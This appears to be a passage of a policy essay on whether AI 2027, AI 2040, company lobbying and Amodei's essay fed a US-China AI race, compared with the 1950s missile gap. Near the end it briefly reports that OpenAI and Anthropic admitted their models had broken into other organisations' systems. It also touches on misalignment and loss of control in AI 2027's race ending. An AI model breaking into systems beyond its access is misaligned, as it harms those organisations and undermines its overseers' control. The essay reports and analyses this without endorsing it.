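Anyone can check the first step by reading the scenario. The second is harder to check, because an official who says China is racing may have believed it before reading the scenario. Suppose an official would recommend a crash programme once he put the chance that China is racing above 10%. A scenario that raised his estimate from 8% to 12% would change his advice, but a larger rise from 60% to 80% would not.

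Establishing the third step requires evidence of a decision that would have gone differently without the belief. The fourth step requires evidence that the rival sped up because of what the first country did, rather than for its own reasons. For example, ChatGPT's success helped persuade Chinese leaders to loosen their AI rules in 2023, and it would have done so even if nobody in Washington had mentioned a race.

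A scenario can also prevent the race it predicts, by making officials afraid enough of misalignment to slow down. The same text could push some readers towards racing and others away from it, so its overall effect is hard to guess from its contents.

### How American companies used the China argument

The best evidence about the second and third steps concerns company lobbying, not scenarios. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* follows the argument from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence contractors and technology companies soon began citing the Chinese threat. The table lists some of the main examples.

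| Date | Who | What they said or published | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Told the Senate that restrictions would make America fall behind Chinese competitors | Freedom to develop technologies such as facial recognition |
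| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt | Warned that China's plans and progress should concern all Americans | More research money, five times the Pentagon's AI spending, tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Paid for a website saying that a California bill would let China take the lead | Defeat of SB 1047, which would have required safety tests |
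| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI | Bought a full-page newspaper advert telling Trump that America must win the "AI War" | A five-point plan to win the race |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan | Faster datacentre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |

One official who looked into Altman's 2017 claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch." In its 2025 submission, OpenAI invoked China in support of every policy it proposed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that Google submitted its own advice on the same day and described a "global AI competition" that policy would decide. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry representatives there also frequently appealed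 to competition and hostility between countries.

These documents show what companies said, but not how much difference it made. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion while both were warning about China, but the Pentagon might have bought their software anyway. The China argument also failed at least once. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and adverts quoted by Lawfare said "we can't let China get the upper hand," but Congress didn't enact the ban.

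Companies have also used the argument to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China can't catch up. Nvidia has called the controls misguided and argues that America wins by selling its technology worldwide. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, agreed that Chinese AI should run on American chips. An official who believed all three would conclude that the United States must beat China, but would still have to decide whether to sell China any chips.

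### Where the story began, whom it serves and whether it is true

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, made the best-known case against the race story in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a May 2025 paper. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he says that the US-China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction." He also says that the stronger versions are promoted almost exclusively by people in the West, who increasingly use them to justify policies that favour AI companies. The *Transformer* article draws on later research that its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two works aren't independent.

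His case combines claims about the story's origin, the interests behind it and its truth, and the evidence for each is different.

Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that "US-associated actors" built and promoted almost all of the narrative of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance. This is plausible for that narrative, but less so for the broader idea that the two countries are competing in AI, because a Chinese plan alarmed Washington in 2017. Ó hÉigeartaigh's early paper with Cave acknowledged that race rhetoric reflected real changes, including China's announcement of ambitious goals. In any case, a narrative's origin is weak evidence about its accuracy. If Beijing did have a secret AGI programme, American officials would probably be among the first foreigners to talk about it.

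The claim about interests has the most support. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms race framing a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites Stargate, a $500 billion datacentre project that its supporters justify by the need to stay competitive. Abiri argues that politicians also benefit, because a race is a simple story to tell voters.

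But a warning can be true even if people profit from it. Aschenbrenner's investment fund reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, which has no bearing on whether China will try to build superintelligence. Critics of the race story have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded two of the think tanks that the article says influenced President Biden's policy on China.

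Abiri sets aside the question of motive. He accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether removing safety rules would help to win it. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If leads disappear that quickly, a country that gives up its safety rules to gain a few months will soon lose its lead and still be without the rules.

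Whether the story is false depends on the version. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy aimed at long-term development. China's published plans and budgets mostly support his account of the government, but less clearly his account of companies such as DeepSeek. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin considers the competition and its risks real, but questions the belief that the first country to reach AGI wins a permanent advantage and that the United States should therefore accelerate as hard as it can.

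The claim that China isn't racing could also stop being true. If Beijing started a crash programme in 2028, supporters of the race story would say they had been right, and critics would say the story had caused the programme. The order of events would help to decide between them. The critics' view would be more plausible if the programme followed a new round of chip controls or an American crash programme, and the supporters' view would be more plausible if it followed a technical breakthrough in China.

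### What Vice President Vance took from AI 2027

In May 2025, about seven weeks after *AI 2027* came out, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had recently interviewed. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because if China didn't pause too, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

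The critic SE Gyges treats this answer as evidence that *AI 2027* failed as a warning. Gyges argues that readers broadly take it as a recommendation, whatever its authors intended, and as a cautionary tale about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. The story spends so much time on spies and stolen weights that the danger of misalignment gets lost. Gyges also finds it suspicious that only American AI turns out to be aligned, because this makes safety and American victory look like the same goal.

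That last criticism is partly fair, since DeepCent's models are misaligned in both endings. But in the race ending, the decision to keep ahead of China leads to disaster, so a reader who concluded from it that America should hurry would have missed its main point.

A note in *AI 2027* says that people sometimes present a recommendation as a prediction in the hope that predicting it will make it happen. The authors say they "emphatically are not doing this" and hope the events don't happen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, also describe *AI 2027* as predicting a race without endorsing one.

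This settles what the authors wanted, but Gyges's complaint is about what readers learned. The authors could reply that leaving out the race would have made the forecast less honest, and that they aren't responsible for officials who ignore half of it. That defence is reasonable if their picture of China is accurate, but weaker where the picture rests on guesses, and weaker still where they left out something that might have changed a reader's mind. *AI 2027* gives China's offer of arms control a single sentence, so an official who doubts that China would ever pause finds little reason in it to reconsider.

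Vance's answer could also count as progress for people who want governments to take loss of control seriously. American officials had treated China as the main rival in technology for years, and the vice president might have dismissed a pause outright. Instead, he said he didn't know.

### Did the scenario change American policy?

*AI 2027* probably did not give Vance his view of the race. In February 2025, two months before it was published, he told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry and that authoritarian regimes were using stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces. President Trump had signed an order on American AI leadership in January. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

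Later policy doesn't look much like a response to the scenario either. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance, but it defines winning mainly as getting the world to use American technology. Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". In December 2025 the government approved the sale of H200 chips to China, which it would hardly have done if it believed *AI 2027*. Rendall and colleagues cite such decisions as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently been racing. Some foreign policy readers rejected the scenario altogether. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, calls it "speculative science fiction".

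The case that similar ideas influenced the Biden administration is stronger. *Transformer* describes how some Biden officials came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. *WIRED* traced much of the work on the October 2022 chip controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. If that account is right, stories about AI affect policy most when the people who believe them get government jobs, and much less when a vice president reads a scenario once.

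But officials also had ordinary military reasons to restrict the chips, and they introduced the controls a month before the release of ChatGPT, which made AGI a common subject in Washington. It is hard to say how much of the policy depended on the belief in a race to AGI.

The final step, China's response, is easier to see with policies than with stories. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American technology controls provoke Chinese countermeasures, which lead to further American controls. It warns that a cornered China will look for leverage, possibly over Taiwan. This escalation is consistent with the argument that scenarios can be self-fulfilling, but it would also happen if Washington's fears were justified from the start.

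At least one remark hints that American words matter by themselves. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there pointed out that its opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one person's comment, but race talk could plausibly weaken the cautious side of a debate inside the rival government without convincing its leaders of anything about AGI. A scenario would have more trouble doing this directly, since several of the early Chinese reports on *AI 2027* left out the race.

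### Does AI 2040 answer the charge?

*AI 2040* seems designed for an official who shares Vance's worry that China wouldn't pause, because so much of it is about catching a government that cheats. The American government is praised in the story for making a deal, so the book's advice is hard to mistake for a call to win the race.

It answers Gyges less completely, because the story still assumes that the two countries will race unless they agree not to, and that China will cheat where it can. An official could accept both assumptions, decide that the deal is unrealistic and go back to racing. The authors don't expect governments to adopt their plan, which would make that decision easier. But a plan that assumed an honest China would hardly have been useful, because officials who distrust Beijing would have stopped reading it.

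The scenario also came out 15 months after *AI 2027*, and the same people may not read it. The authors could reduce the risk next time by publishing the race and the way out of it together, with as much detail about the negotiations as about the espionage.

### A slower pace, but only within the lead

The dispute over Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* shows how hard it is to argue for caution without repeating the race story. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay in September 2026. He wants AI development to slow down, but argues that companies in democracies can slow only as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows. If they slowed further, China could pull ahead, which he says "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world." In his view, this is because Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American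 companies are carefully preventing, and because China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily.

The size of the lead therefore limits how long American companies can slow down for safety without losing it. If they are eight months ahead and work at half speed while Chinese companies carry on as before, the lead is gone after 16 months. A two-year lead would last four years. Anyone who accepts this reasoning and wants more time for safety has a motive to widen the lead first, for example with the tighter chip controls that Anthropic already supports. China could respond to those controls by speeding up, which would use up the extra time.

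Bauschard, who teaches debate, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without explaining it. A country can lead on mathematics benchmarks without leading in drones, and an advantage that lasts only until the next model release may not matter. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming, in the passage on China, that it will obey whichever government owns it.

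Bauschard's strongest objection is that an overwhelming American lead could make Chinese leaders think they had one last chance to act. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

Amodei could answer that no American government would support a slowdown that ignored China, so only a conditional slowdown is possible. He would probably be right about the politics, but the claim that American companies are carefully preventing alignment risks is hard to accept after a summer in which both OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The condition also assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. If Chinese developers rely on American progress as heavily as Kokotajlo believes, a slowdown would shrink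 America's lead less quickly than the arithmetic suggests, and American companies could be more cautious than Amodei allows.

### The missile gap

The closest historical comparison is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union tested a long-range missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. American intelligence agencies then estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, tended to give the highest estimates. Newspaper columnists and Democratic politicians accused President Eisenhower of letting the country fall behind, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

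The missile gap was in fact in America's favour. With the help of early satellite photographs, analysts cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers in September 1961. By then, Kennedy had sped up the American missile programmes. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962, Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. The Soviet Union then built up its own force until it roughly matched the American one.

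This sequence resembles the four steps quite closely, and it supports the comparison that Rendall and colleagues draw between AI lobbying and earlier cases in which groups with special access to information exaggerated foreign threats. It also shows why such stories catch on, since the Soviet tests were real and Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. DeepSeek's models and China's 2017 plan are also real, and people can draw exaggerated conclusions from them in good faith.

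The comparison has limits. The Soviet Union did want long-range missiles and would presumably have built more eventually, whatever Kennedy did. The false estimates also came from inside the government and drew on classified evidence, so they had far more authority than a scenario published online. And analysts could count missile launchers in satellite photographs, but they can't use photographs to tell whether Chinese leaders intend to build superintelligence.

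Better information didn't reverse the American build-up. In February 1961, weeks after taking office, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. The administration asked Congress for more missiles the following month.
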